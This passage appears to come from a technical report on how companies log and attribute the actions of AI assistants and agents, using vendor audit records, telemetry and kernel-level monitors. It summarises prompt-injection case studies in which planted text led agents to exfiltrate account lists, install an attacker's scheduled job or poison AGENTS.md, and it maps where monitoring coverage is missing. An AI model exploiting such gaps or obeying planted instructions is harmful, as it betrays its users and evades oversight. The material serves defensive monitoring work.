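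The trace also ends at the assistant unless the assistant's program passes the trace identifier to the file server and the server records it. The conventions standardize only names, so a vendor can follow them and still leave fields empty.

### Logging at a gateway for MCP tools

A company can also collect records through an MCP gateway, a program it controls that sits between assistants and MCP servers. Each request from an assistant to a server is a structured message containing the tool's name and arguments. The gateway checks the request against the company's rules, forwards it and passes back the result. It can log the tool, arguments, result, time and credential the assistant presented, in one format for every vendor's assistant.

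The gateway's log identifies the user only if the credential does, and it includes a session identifier only if the assistant sends one. It also lacks the analyst's prompt and the model's other responses, which travel between the assistant and the model provider. The log can therefore show that someone's assistant emailed the sales inbox and include the full text of the email, but not what the analyst asked for.

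Tools that don't use the gateway, such as Codex's built-in shell tool, leave no entry in its log. An MCP server started on the laptop normally exchanges messages with the assistant directly, not through the gateway. If desk-assistant read the complaints with a built-in file tool and used MCP only for the address book and the mail, the gateway would log two of its fifteen tool calls and miss the other thirteen, including access to the spreadsheet.

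### Microsoft 365 Copilot: files, but no prompt text

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. If a company has auditing on, Purview writes a `CopilotInteraction` record for an exchange between a user and Copilot. According to Microsoft, the record can name the user, the agent and its version, the model and the program where the exchange took place. Its most useful part is `AccessedResources`, a list of the files, emails and other items that Copilot used. For each item, the list can show the action (such as read or modify), whether the action succeeded, the sensitivity label and whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in the item.

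If the analyst had used Copilot and the record was complete, an investigator could find the exchange by searching for refund-disputes.xlsx. A prompt injection flag would point directly to the malicious complaint. If the flag was unset, the investigator would know only that the detector had found nothing.

Some fields can be empty. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* reproduces two sample records from December 2023. In the first, a user worked with Copilot in a Word document, but `AccessedResources` and the model details are empty. The document appears only under `Contexts`, the field for where the user was at the time, so a search for a file should cover both `Contexts` and `AccessedResources`. The second record lists a document that Copilot read and gives a model name without a version.

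Both samples contain an identifier for the prompt and one for the response, but none of the conversation's text. Microsoft's statement elsewhere that the audit log captures prompts and responses is easy to misread, because the text is stored in the user's mailbox. An investigator whose role allows her to view content can retrieve the text with eDiscovery, Microsoft's search tool for legal cases, or with Purview's activity explorer. If a retention policy has deleted the messages, the audit record may still show that the exchange took place but no longer lead to its text.

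Security teams often start in Microsoft Defender, a threat-detection product. Its `CloudAppEvents` table receives a copy of the Copilot events. *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025) lists the copy's contents as time, user, app, agent name and type of action. The table omits the prompt, the response, and Purview's findings about sensitive information and broken policies. In Defender, an investigator would see the analyst's task as one or more uses of Copilot, and would have to switch to Purview to find out what the analyst asked.

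Microsoft (2026) calls its AI telemetry "metadata-first" in announcing a playbook for investigators. Under the playbook, investigators first establish who used which AI service and when, then which resources it accessed, and only then weigh alerts such as a detected prompt injection. That order suits the records and works well for finding out how far a leak extends, but it is less helpful for working out what a user meant.

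Copilot records can also fail to reach the company's SIEM. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), published by the security training organisation SANS, describes five places where administrators have to configure Microsoft 365 logging. If nobody subscribes to the Audit.General feed, Copilot activity is left out of the export without an error message. An analyst who finds no Copilot events in the SIEM should first check whether any have ever arrived.

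Auditing of Microsoft's own AI products comes with the standard service, but a company has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing to audit non-Microsoft AI apps. Purview keeps its records of those apps for 180 days.

### The Copilot records that left out files

For a time, the most useful field in the Copilot record was unreliable. The audit log sometimes omitted the name of a file that Copilot had opened and summarised. Zack Korman described the defect in August 2025 in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a post on the blog of Pistachio, a security training company. He had found it on 4 July while testing a product that depended on the log. A user could cause the omission deliberately, he found, but it could also happen by chance.

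An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files through Copilot, and a later search of the audit log for those files would have found nothing. The ordinary file log wouldn't have shown the access either. Korman notes that when Copilot reads a file, Microsoft by design writes a `CopilotInteraction` record instead of the usual event for a user opening a file.

Korman's post also describes Microsoft's response. He reported the problem at once, and by 10 July Copilot was behaving differently. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical", and told him the full fix would be out on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, on the grounds that customers would not need to do anything to get the fix. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the problem. Korman later learned that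 Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same flaw about a year earlier.

Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for the software, which customers didn't have to update, but not for the records. A company that closed an investigation in June 2025 because Copilot's log didn't name a certain file would have had good reason to reopen it. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test after the fix in which the audit record again named the files Copilot had consulted. One test is limited evidence that the fix works in every case, but it came from outside Microsoft. In records from before 18 August 2025, a missing file name is weak evidence that Copilot didn't read the file.

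### GitHub and Datadog: agents that the vendor recognises

GitHub's audit log marks agents' actions with `actor_is_agent`. It links an action to a session with `agent_session_id`, which appears only if an agent session produced the event. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* also lists the action, such as proposing a code change, and `user`, the person who initiated it. Enterprise account owners can view these events for the past 180 days.

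These fields show who acted and for whom, but they don't include the prompt. GitHub has a separate stream, in public preview, that delivers the full requests to Copilot's API and the responses, cut off at 1 MB per record. It is available to enterprises that manage their users' accounts centrally or use GitHub's data residency service. The documented fields of a streamed record include a user ID, a time and a request ID, but no `agent_session_id`. An investigator may therefore have to match a conversation to an audit event by user and time, which is harder when one developer runs several agents at once.

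Datadog, whose software monitors other companies' systems, has a more detailed scheme with more exceptions. Its audit trail marks an agent's action as `interactive` if a user was present and approved it, or `autonomous` if the system triggered it without a user. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* explains that when an agent acts for a person, the agent's details go into the `usr` field and the person's move to `delegator`. A search for the person under `usr` therefore finds only what she did herself, and investigators have to search both fields to find everything done in her name.

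The same page has an unusually frank table of coverage:

| Agent or route | What the audit trail records |
|---|---|
| Bits SRE, which investigates faults | Agent and mode for most actions, but not all |
| Bits Chat, on its own page | Agent, mode and requesting user |
| Bits Chat, in the panel beside other pages | None of these fields yet |
| Bits Security Analyst | Agent and mode; no user is involved |
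| Agents built with Bits Agent Builder | None of these fields yet |
| Any action through Datadog's MCP server | A mark that the action used MCP |
| Other companies' agents, or a customer's own | Nothing that separates them from normal use of a key or token |

An employee who asks Bits Chat the same question in two places on the screen can therefore leave two kinds of record. The last row matters more for most companies. If desk-assistant connected with the analyst's key, only the MCP route would show that software was involved, and Datadog's mark for that route doesn't by itself identify the agent.

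### Claude: transcripts for content, telemetry for approvals

Anthropic offers companies three kinds of record for its Claude assistants, each useful for answering different questions. These assistants include Cowork, which carries out office tasks with a user's files and tools, and Claude Code, which writes and runs software.

The audit log is the simplest of the three. It is available only to companies on the Enterprise plan and covers the past 180 days. Anthropic's list of what it records includes events such as sign-ins, new conversations and uploaded files, but not tool calls or the titles or text of conversations. For the complaints task, the log would be little more useful than a sign-in log.

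The Compliance API, an interface for legal and security teams, supplies much more. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* gives a sample transcript in which a user asks Claude to fix a failing test. It contains the request, the model's name, a call to the `Read` tool with the file's path, and the text the tool returned. The session record includes the user's ID. A transcript of the complaints task would contain the analyst's request, all fifteen tool calls and the text of the complaints, which is nearly everything an investigator needs to choose between the explanations.

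There are gaps in the transcripts, and some would matter here:

- By default, each tool result is cut at 10,000 bytes. The twelve complaint files average about 16 KB of text, so a planted line near the end of one could be missing. The investigator can request up to about 1 MiB.
- Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders. If a customer had sent a scanned letter with a hidden instruction, the transcript wouldn't show the instruction.
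- Anthropic leaves out the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the model's intermediate reasoning. An instruction planted in a tool's description would be invisible as well.
- The documented fields don't include one for approvals.

For sessions on a user's machine, Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its servers, without installing anything on the machine. The assistant's program sends the conversation history, which could therefore include responses that Claude never gave. Anthropic compares this history with the responses it captured and labels any assistant message it can't match as `client_asserted`, meaning that nobody has verified who wrote it.

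Some cloud sessions, such as the runs of a scheduled task, belong to an agent. Their records have the agent's ID in place of the user's, and a separate field, `started_by_user`, can name the person who started the session. Filtering the list of cloud sessions by user leaves out all agent-owned sessions, including those the user started. Datadog's users face the same problem with `delegator`.

The third record, a stream of OpenTelemetry events, includes the missing approvals. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork can send these events to the company's own systems, including its SIEM, as the work happens. They include each tool call, with its duration and whether it succeeded, each request to the model, and each decision to allow or refuse a tool. An identifier called `prompt.id` links all of them to the prompt that triggered them, so in the complaints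 case one search would return the whole task.

According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference for these events, the logs record each approval decision as "accept" or "reject". A source field shows whether the decision came from the user on that occasion, from the user's earlier permanent choice, or from a configured rule. Cowork can also let a classifier, a second automatic check, approve calls without asking the user. Anthropic has since added a field for the classifier's verdict, and these events have "config" as their source. An investigator who counted every "accept" as a human decision would therefore misattribute these automatic approvals to users.

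By default, current versions of Cowork send only metadata and leave out prompts, responses and tool arguments. An administrator can include them by setting a policy on each device, but some older versions of the desktop app send content even if nobody has set the policy. The user's email address and the paths of connected folders are always included. Even when tool arguments are included, each string is limited to 512 characters, according to Anthropic's reference. The 2,940-character email in the example would lose more than four fifths of its text, perhaps including the addresses. Cowork sends the size of a tool's result but not its content.

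A company that wants both the text and the approvals therefore needs the transcripts and the telemetry. Both can carry the same form of Anthropic account ID, so the company can match them by user, and then by time and tool call.

### Which modes the exports cover

An employee may use the same assistant in a desktop app, a browser and a phone, and a compliance export may cover only some of them. OpenAI's equivalent for ChatGPT is its Compliance Platform, which OpenAI offers to Enterprise and Edu customers. For the modes that Anthropic and OpenAI mention, the coverage is as follows:

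| Where the employee uses the assistant | In the compliance export? |
|---|---|
| Cowork in the Claude desktop app, on the user's machine | Yes |
| Cowork started on the web or a phone | Yes |
| Claude Code on a laptop, signed in with the company's Enterprise account | Yes |
| Claude Code with a separate API key, or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud | No |
| Claude Code running in the cloud | No |
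| The chat in Claude's extension for the Chrome browser | Yes |
| Claude add-ins for Microsoft 365 and for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides | Yes |
| ChatGPT's record mode for meetings | Yes, except for imported past meetings |
| ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser | No, as of July 2026 |

The two rows for Claude Code on a laptop could describe the same developer on the same machine. The company gets a transcript if she signs in with her work account, but not if she enters an API key from Anthropic's developer platform. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* confirms that the Compliance API doesn't supply prompts or responses for that platform.

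The Atlas browser has the largest gap in the table. Websites may be unable to tell a browser agent from its user, which makes the browser's own records important. OpenAI listed Atlas as sending no logs to the compliance interface and not connecting to SIEM or eDiscovery tools. It also warned that an employer's retention and deletion rules may not cover some of the browser's data, including agent activity. Employers who need to know whether a user or an agent took an action have a strong reason to keep Atlas away from sensitive systems until that changes.

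OpenAI announced in December 2025 that customers could export logs for the rest of ChatGPT as unalterable files, with a delay of minutes. The new categories were administrators' actions, sign-ins and use of Codex. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, a page about a tool for copying this data, lists tables for Codex tasks and users' automations. The table names don't show whether every Codex command and its arguments are recorded. Only people signed in to an Enterprise or Edu workspace can read OpenAI's documentation for the export interface, so a prospective buyer should ask for a sample export of one agent session.

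Evidence can also be missing because of a company's licence or retention rules. Cowork's telemetry is available on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, but session transcripts require Enterprise. Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on users' machines for six years unless the company sets a different period. In organisations set up for US health-privacy rules (HIPAA), it keeps them for at most 30 days, and only for Cowork and Claude Code. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, there are no transcripts of those sessions. Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention period and are deleted when somebody deletes the session.

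A company that turns the export on only after an incident will miss much of this data. Anthropic warns that transcripts of sessions on users' machines are captured only while the Compliance API is on, and that earlier ones can't be added later.

### The products against the list

The table compares five of these records with the eight fields. "Not listed" means that the vendor's description of the record doesn't include that field. The table leaves out GitHub's separate preview stream.

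| Field | Purview, for Copilot | GitHub | Datadog | Claude transcripts | Cowork telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent acted for one | Yes | Yes |
| Agent | Name and version | Flag | Name | Product | Product and version |
| Session | Thread ID | Yes, for session events | For MCP calls | Yes | Yes, plus prompt ID |
| Model | Yes, sometimes empty | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, on users' machines | Yes |
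| Tool arguments | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, cut by default | Optional, cut |
| Data touched | Files and other items | Not listed | Not listed | In tool calls and results | Folders; file paths optional |
| Approval | Not listed | Not listed | Implied by `interactive` mode | Not listed | Decision and source |
| Result | Success or failure | Not listed | Not listed | Text returned | Success and size |

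No column is complete. Purview would be the quickest way to find every exchange that used the refund spreadsheet, and the Claude transcripts would be the best evidence of a planted instruction. Only Cowork's telemetry distinguishes the analyst's click from a rule that she or an administrator had set.

Documentation also doesn't always accurately describe what a product logs, as the Copilot defect showed. A company can check by giving the assistant a harmless task with a known file and a known recipient, then looking for both in the exported records. It should repeat the test after major updates and in every place where employees can open the assistant, because Datadog's two chat windows, for example, would give different results.

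The test should include a task in which the assistant runs a program. If the model issues the command `python tidy.py`, a Claude transcript contains the command and whatever text the assistant sent back to the model. It doesn't list the files the script opened or the servers it contacted, because Anthropic records only what reaches its own servers. Evidence of those actions has to come from the computer that ran the script.

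## How can actions on a computer be traced to a model's response?

Suppose the analyst asks desk-assistant to put the complaint files into a common format, and the model responds with a tool call that runs `python tidy.py`. The assistant's log and the laptop's own logs might then contain these entries:

```
AGENT    10:02:07.14  session=s-81c2  call=c-04
         tool=run_command  command="python tidy.py"
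PROCESS  10:02:07.31  user=m.terhune  pid=4127
         command="python tidy.py"
FILE     10:02:07.52  pid=4127  op=read
         path=/complaints/q3/refund-disputes.xlsx
NETWORK  10:02:07.91  pid=4127  op=connect
         host=upload.example
```

The agent entry shows the command in the model's response, and the other three show what ran. The operating system gives every running program, or *process*, a number called a `pid`, which links the file read and the connection to the script. But the agent entry has no `pid`, and the laptop's entries have no session identifier. An investigator can only infer from the matching text and close times that the two `python tidy.py` entries belong together. That inference could be wrong if the analyst was running the same script in another window that minute.

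Zheng and colleagues, whose backdoor example involved the same problem, call it a semantic gap. Several research groups have tried to close it by collecting both kinds of evidence on the same machine.

### Monitoring from inside the kernel

A program must make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. This request is called a *system call*. A monitor in the kernel can record system calls from any program, including a script that the model has just written.

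Linux lets administrators add such a monitor with eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the kernel. An administrator attaches a program to a type of event, such as the start of a process, and the kernel runs it whenever that event occurs. A mistake inside the kernel could crash the machine, so a component called the verifier checks each program first. According to *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier rejects a program unless it can establish, among other things, that the program will finish and use memory correctly. Only simple programs pass, so most of the analysis happens outside the kernel.

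The kernel also knows which process started which. For the script, the process tree would look like this:

```
terminal                 pid 4011
  desk-assistant         pid 4090
    bash                 pid 4126
      python tidy.py     pid 4127
```

The script's chain of parent processes shows whether it came from the assistant or from another window, but not which of the assistant's tool calls started it or which model response contained that call.

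### AgentSight: descent, timing and matching text

AgentSight, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, also records the prompts an agent sends to the model and the responses it receives. An agent's program normally passes its prompt to an encryption library such as OpenSSL before sending it. AgentSight uses eBPF to monitor the library's read and write functions, where it can copy the prompt before encryption and the response after decryption. The company doesn't have to change the agent's code or decrypt network traffic, but it has to attach the monitor to the right library function, which can differ between agents.

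A second eBPF program records new processes, opened files and network connections. It keeps only events from the agent and its descendant processes, because a busy computer produces far too many events to keep them all.

AgentSight then links the two streams using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event falls within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in a system call.

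Suppose the response containing `python tidy.py` arrived at 10:02:07.10. The script starts 210 milliseconds later, under desk-assistant, with the same command text, so all three clues link it to the response. The spreadsheet is harder to link because the script reads it after 420 milliseconds, within the longest window, but the file's name isn't in the response. Only descent links the connection to the assistant, because it comes after 810 milliseconds, too late for the window, and the server isn't mentioned in the response either.

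Process ancestry is enough to trace an action to a response if the assistant runs one command at a time. If it runs several at once, two scripts can have the same parent process and start within the same time window, so the investigator has to rely on the matching text. Zheng and colleagues claim that the three clues together "definitively establish" cause, but they don't report how many of the links were correct.

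After AgentSight links the events, a second language model processes the resulting trace in the role of a security analyst. It assesses whether the actions fit the request and gives a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a prompt injection. They asked a coding agent to download and build a software project whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read the computer's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server, as if this were part of the build. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered the attack from the web page visit to the outgoing data. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the stated goal.

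If an investigator had a similar trace of the complaints task, without the cut that Anthropic makes to its transcripts by default, she could look for a planted instruction herself and wouldn't have to accept the second model's verdict.

That verdict is the less convincing part of the test. Sending a list of accounts to a stranger is clearly not part of building software, but including a customer's address in a summary might be an honest mistake. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the second model flags harmless work. The second model also reads the planted text, which could mislead it as well as the agent.

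### Effects that come later

Suppose the analyst asks for a fresh summary every Monday. The assistant writes a script, adds it to the computer's list of scheduled jobs and finishes. On Monday at six, cron, the Linux program that runs scheduled jobs, starts the script:

```
cron                     pid 812
  bash                   pid 9350
    python weekly.py     pid 9351
```

The assistant isn't in this tree and may not even be running. AgentSight's filter would exclude the script because the script doesn't descend from the agent. Widening the filter wouldn't help much, because the model's response came days earlier and the time window closed after half a second. An investigator would see a script running under the analyst's account while she was asleep.

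A file can also carry an effect from one agent session to another. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md, when they start work in a folder. If one session adds a bad instruction to that file, another session may follow it a week later. AgentSight could record both sessions but would not link them, because they belong to separate process trees. The trace of the later session would show that the agent read AGENTS.md, but not who added the instruction.

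### AgentLoupe: labels that travel with files

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, deal with delayed effects by attaching the link to the things the agent touches. Like AgentSight, their system reads model traffic at the encryption library. When it sees a new prompt, it creates a numbered label and passes it on according to fixed rules. For the Monday summary, the label would travel like this:

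1. The assistant's program sends the analyst's request to the model, and AgentLoupe gives the program label 17.
2. The program starts a shell to carry out a tool call. The shell inherits label 17.
3. The shell writes `weekly.py`, and AgentLoupe stores label 17 against the file.
4. On Monday a process started by cron opens and runs the file. That process takes on label 17.
5. The process connects to a server, and AgentLoupe stores the label against the connection too.

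A search for label 17 would then return the original request, the script and Monday's connection, even though the assistant finished long before. The method needs no time window and works no matter which program started the script.

But labels can spread too far. If a backup program opens `weekly.py`, it could take on label 17 and pass it to every file it writes, until the label covers much of the computer. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt. When a session with an inherited label receives such a prompt, the new label replaces the old one, and the log links the two. Other rules stop an older label from overwriting a newer one or crossing from one session into another, though the log still records the contact. Users can also set labels to expire, but a two-week expiry would lose track of a monthly job.

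Bao and colleagues report two case studies using AgentLoupe. In the first, an agent installed a scheduled job that opened a connection giving an attacker control of the computer. AgentLoupe's 165 log entries linked the request, the script, the delayed run and the connection. In the second, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md during one session, and the instruction was carried out in a later session after an ordinary request from the user. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries and linked the two sessions through the file. A second language model classified both traces as attacks, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

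Those scores are the model's own ratings and don't mean that it is right 95% or 90% of the time. Bao and colleagues say nobody has yet measured how often the labels link unrelated events or miss real connections. This gap matters more than the success of two demonstrations, because an investigator needs to know how far to trust a label on an employee's file. They also argue convincingly from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both attacks, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

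AgentLoupe can also lose part of a long prompt. It captures at most about 128 KiB from a single encrypted record and marks what it cuts.

Cui and colleagues built a narrower system on the same principle. Agent-Warden labels processes and files but doesn't read model traffic, so it can trace a file back to an agent but not to a particular prompt. In their test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program read it later. They ran the test 30 times for each combination of two processor types and two ways of storing the labels, and Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain all 120 times. This is good evidence that the labels are passed along reliably, but little evidence of accuracy in ordinary office work, because they had designed the chain in advance.

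They also acknowledge two limits of Agent-Warden that matter for attribution. When a process ends, Agent-Warden passes its label to the parent process, even if the parent used nothing from it. This keeps very short tasks in the record, but it also creates some false links. Agent-Warden's file labels disappear when the computer restarts, or when it runs short of memory and discards its stored details about a file, so a label on `weekly.py` might not last until Monday. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in eBPF's tables in memory, and Bao and colleagues don't report testing whether the labels survive a restart.

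### How much the monitoring slows a computer down

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming tasks with and without AgentSight. Bao and colleagues later timed AgentLoupe on similar tasks and ran AgentSight again on their own machine. The figures are the extra time each task took:

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
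| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The abstract of the AgentSight paper gives the overhead as less than 3%, which is true of the average (2.9%) but not of two of the three tasks. The smaller differences in the table probably mean little, because Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times and Bao and colleagues five times, and an agent can take a different number of steps on each run. When Bao and colleagues switched off the part of AgentLoupe that passes on labels, compilation was 0.1% faster than with no monitor.

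AgentLoupe's higher figures for writing and compiling code are more believable, since updating a label at every file operation adds work. Even so, compilation took only 1.8 seconds longer. Cui and colleagues measured 0.2% to 3.5% overhead for Agent-Warden, but they used an artificial loop of process and file operations without any model calls, so their figures aren't comparable with the others.

Few companies would reject any of these systems over a slowdown of this size, but their accuracy is less certain. The published evidence on tracing attacks is one injection test for AgentSight, two case studies for AgentLoupe and one scripted scenario for Agent-Warden, all on Linux. Both sets of timings were measured with Claude Code. Office employees mostly use Windows or macOS, and a product that worked well with one coding agent on a Linux server could still do badly with an assistant that edits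 spreadsheets.

### What security products offer on Windows and macOS

Companies usually monitor laptops with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records processes, file changes and network connections and sends the records to a central system. *ADR* (2026) points out that these tools predate agents that use MCP and lack the context needed to determine why an action happened. In May 2026 the consultancy Security Risk Advisors examined how much EDR records can still show about the reasons for an action.

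Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) uses Claude Cowork on Windows with Microsoft Defender as its case study. Cowork acts under the user's account, and the paper notes that no field in Defender marks an action as an AI's. Tracing an action is difficult when the assistant operates another program. For example, if Cowork opens Word and edits a document, Defender records Word as the program that made the change.

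Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026) therefore gives each event a score out of 100. A process that Cowork started directly gets 25 points and a grandchild process gets 15. An event gets 20 points if it happened within five minutes of known Cowork activity, 12 points if within 15 minutes, and 5 points if within 45 minutes. A score of 90 or more means that the AI acted directly. A score from 50 to 79 gets the label "AI-mediated", meaning that another program probably acted for the assistant.

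Suppose Excel opens the refund spreadsheet two minutes after Cowork read it. The event gets 25 points because Cowork recently used the same file, 15 because the account and Windows session match, and 20 for the timing. The total is 60, so the model labels the event AI-mediated. But the score would also be 60 if the analyst had opened the spreadsheet herself to check Cowork's work.

Security Risk Advisors acknowledges this and advises against automatic alerts for AI-mediated events. It chose the points by hand and published no error rates, so a score of 60 is not a 60% probability. Several AI sessions on one computer can also make the timing ambiguous. Cowork runs partly in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and Defender on the host records little of what happens there. Still, the scores are a sensible way to choose which events to investigate first, and they use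 records many companies already have.

Vendors are now also collecting information from the agents themselves. Some agents offer *hooks*, points at which the agent's program passes data to another program and can wait for its decision. Defender uses them to inspect the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each result afterwards. Microsoft describes these as quick checks at fixed points rather than continuous monitoring of the agent's process. A hook, like a Claude transcript, would show the command `python tidy.py` and its output but not the files the script opened, so Defender would still need ordinary EDR records for those.

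Hooks also work only for agents that provide them and that the security vendor supports. Microsoft's documentation first listed Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line program, and Microsoft has since added others, including OpenClaw and the chat in ChatGPT's desktop app. In November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced an extension of the protection for local agents on Windows. Defender's inventory of agents also covers macOS, but it is of little use for identifying individual tasks, because Microsoft counts a single agent even if an employee runs Claude Code in 15 folders on a laptop.

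CrowdStrike (2026) promises something closer to AgentSight. Its Falcon Guardian is meant to connect prompts and tool calls to the processes that follow, on Windows, macOS and Linux, and to reconstruct the whole agent session. This would supply the link missing from the analyst's logs. However, the claim applies only to "supported agents", and CrowdStrike gives no figures in its announcement for how often the links are right. A buyer could test it with a script that reads a known file, and then with a scheduled job that reads the file the next day.

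The sensor in *ADR* instead reads the files that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code save on the user's computer. It uses them to rebuild a session as a sequence of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. Without intercepting any traffic, it can recover much of the context that EDR lacks, but it depends on each agent continuing to save this information in a format the sensor can read.

Windows may eventually remove some of this guesswork. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes an early preview in which an agent runs in its own Windows session, under a separate account. Windows attributes everything in that session to the agent's account, so `python tidy.py` and anything the script did would no longer appear under m.terhune. The first release supports only sessions without a visible desktop, so it won't help with an assistant that clicks through Word on the analyst's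 screen.

### When a person and an agent share a terminal

Programmers often work with an agent in a terminal, a window for typed commands. In Claude Code, a user who types `!` before a command runs it directly. According to Anthropic's *Keyboard shortcuts*, Claude doesn't interpret or approve the command, but the command and its output become part of the conversation. If the analyst ran one script this way and the model requested another, the process tree could look like this:

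```
terminal                 pid 4011
  claude                 pid 4090
    bash                 pid 4126
      python tidy.py     pid 4127    requested by the model
    bash                 pid 4188
      python check.py    pid 4189    typed by the analyst
```

Both scripts descend from the agent's program and run under the analyst's account. A rule that attributes every descendant of Claude Code to the AI would therefore wrongly attribute `check.py` to it. AgentLoupe would probably make the same mistake, because a new process inherits its parent's label, and the parent may still have the label of the last prompt. Text matching can also mislead. If the model suggests a command and the analyst then types it after a `!`, the command matches the model's response even though she decided to run it.

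The two kinds of command also influence each other. According to Anthropic, the model in recent versions of Claude Code responds by default to the output of a command the user typed. If the analyst's `check.py` reported an error, for example, the model might request a command to fix it. An investigator would have to distinguish who ran each command from what led to it.

Many code editors pose a related problem because they include both an agent and a terminal for the user, and commands from both descend from the editor's process. Canale and Soulis note that even an editor without an agent can look like an agent, since it may hold a connection to a remote service while it runs commands.

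A separate Windows account for the agent would resolve much of this, but it is least likely to be available for coding agents. Microsoft describes the separate account only for a heavier form of isolation. For coding agents, it recommends a lighter form that restricts which files and sites a process can reach but leaves the process in the user's environment. GitHub Copilot's command-line program already uses this lighter form.

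The most reliable remedy is for the agent's program to pass on whether a command came from the model or the keyboard, since it already has that information. Claude Code can do part of this if a company turns on tracing, which is in beta and off by default. According to Anthropic, each Bash or PowerShell command then receives a variable, `TRACEPARENT`, that identifies the tool call behind it. A script that reads the variable can add its own steps to the same OpenTelemetry trace. An ordinary script like `tidy.py` would not use it, but a monitor that recorded the variable when the process started could link the script to its tool call without relying on timestamps.

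## How can a company find which programs use AI model services?

A monitor such as AgentSight can trace a command to a model's response only if someone has told it which program to watch. The appliance maker can do this for desk-assistant, which it approved. But suppose r.osei in the warranty department has written a forty-line Python script, `triage.py`, that sends each new warranty claim to a model and runs the commands the model chooses. The script has no installer and no vendor audit log, and the IT department doesn't know it exists.

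The usual name for AI tools that employees use without the company's approval is *shadow AI*. Nearly all of these tools send text to a model service, so the company can look for the connection. One run of the script might leave these entries:

```
DNS      13:20:04.11  device=LT-0231
         query=api.model-provider.example  answer=203.0.113.40
TLS      13:20:04.19  device=LT-0231  to=203.0.113.40
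         server_name=api.model-provider.example
         ja4=(client fingerprint)
PROXY    13:20:04.20  user=r.osei  host=api.model-provider.example
NETWORK  13:20:04.19  user=r.osei  pid=6203  to=203.0.113.40
         command="python triage.py"
```

The first three come from the company's network. Only the last, from the laptop itself, names the script.

### What each sign proves

The DNS entry shows that something on the laptop looked up the address of the provider's server. It doesn't prove that a connection followed, because browsers sometimes look up names before the user has clicked anything. A missing lookup is even weaker evidence that there was no connection, because the laptop reuses earlier answers for a while, and a program that keeps one connection open all afternoon needs only one lookup.

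A program opens a TLS connection by sending a message called the Client Hello before encryption begins. Since one address may host many sites, the message normally includes the name of the server the program is connecting to, in a field called `server_name`. This field is better evidence than a DNS lookup because it belongs to an actual connection, but it doesn't identify the program or show what the program sent.

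Some providers also publish their servers' addresses. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists fixed ranges for connections to the Claude API and to the Console, the website where developers manage their accounts, so that customers can write firewall rules. A company can use these ranges to identify connections to Anthropic even if nobody recorded the lookup or the server name. A second list gives the addresses that Anthropic's servers connect from, for example when they call a customer's MCP server. If a company finds those addresses in its own server logs, an assistant may be using one of its tools.

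Address lists need to be kept up to date. For example, Anthropic names several addresses it no longer uses and tells customers to remove them from their rules. Anthropic's address ranges also don't cover every route to its models. Connections to the Claude Platform on AWS go to AWS's addresses instead, according to *IP 地址*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's IP address page.

The Client Hello also lists the encryption methods that the program supports. JA4 condenses this list and some other details into a short code called a fingerprint. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, explains that the message is unique to an application or to the TLS library beneath it. The message from `triage.py` would be unique to its library, so any other Python script with the same library and settings, such as one that backs up files,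 would have the same fingerprint. The fingerprint could show that the connection came from Python and not from Chrome, which makes it unlikely that r.osei was just chatting on a website. It may change whenever the library's makers release an update.

Fingerprints are more useful in combination. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six AI web agents visit test websites. They could tell every agent from human visitors and from the other agents by combining TLS fingerprints with the headers of each web request and browser properties that the test pages collected. But a company that watches encrypted traffic leave its network sees only the TLS fingerprints.

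### Shared addresses and hidden server names

Many model providers put their services behind a content-delivery network, a company whose servers handle traffic for many websites. A single address, such as 203.0.113.40, might then serve a model provider, a newspaper and a shoe shop. An address log can't show which one a program contacted, so an investigator has to rely on the DNS lookup or the name in the Client Hello.

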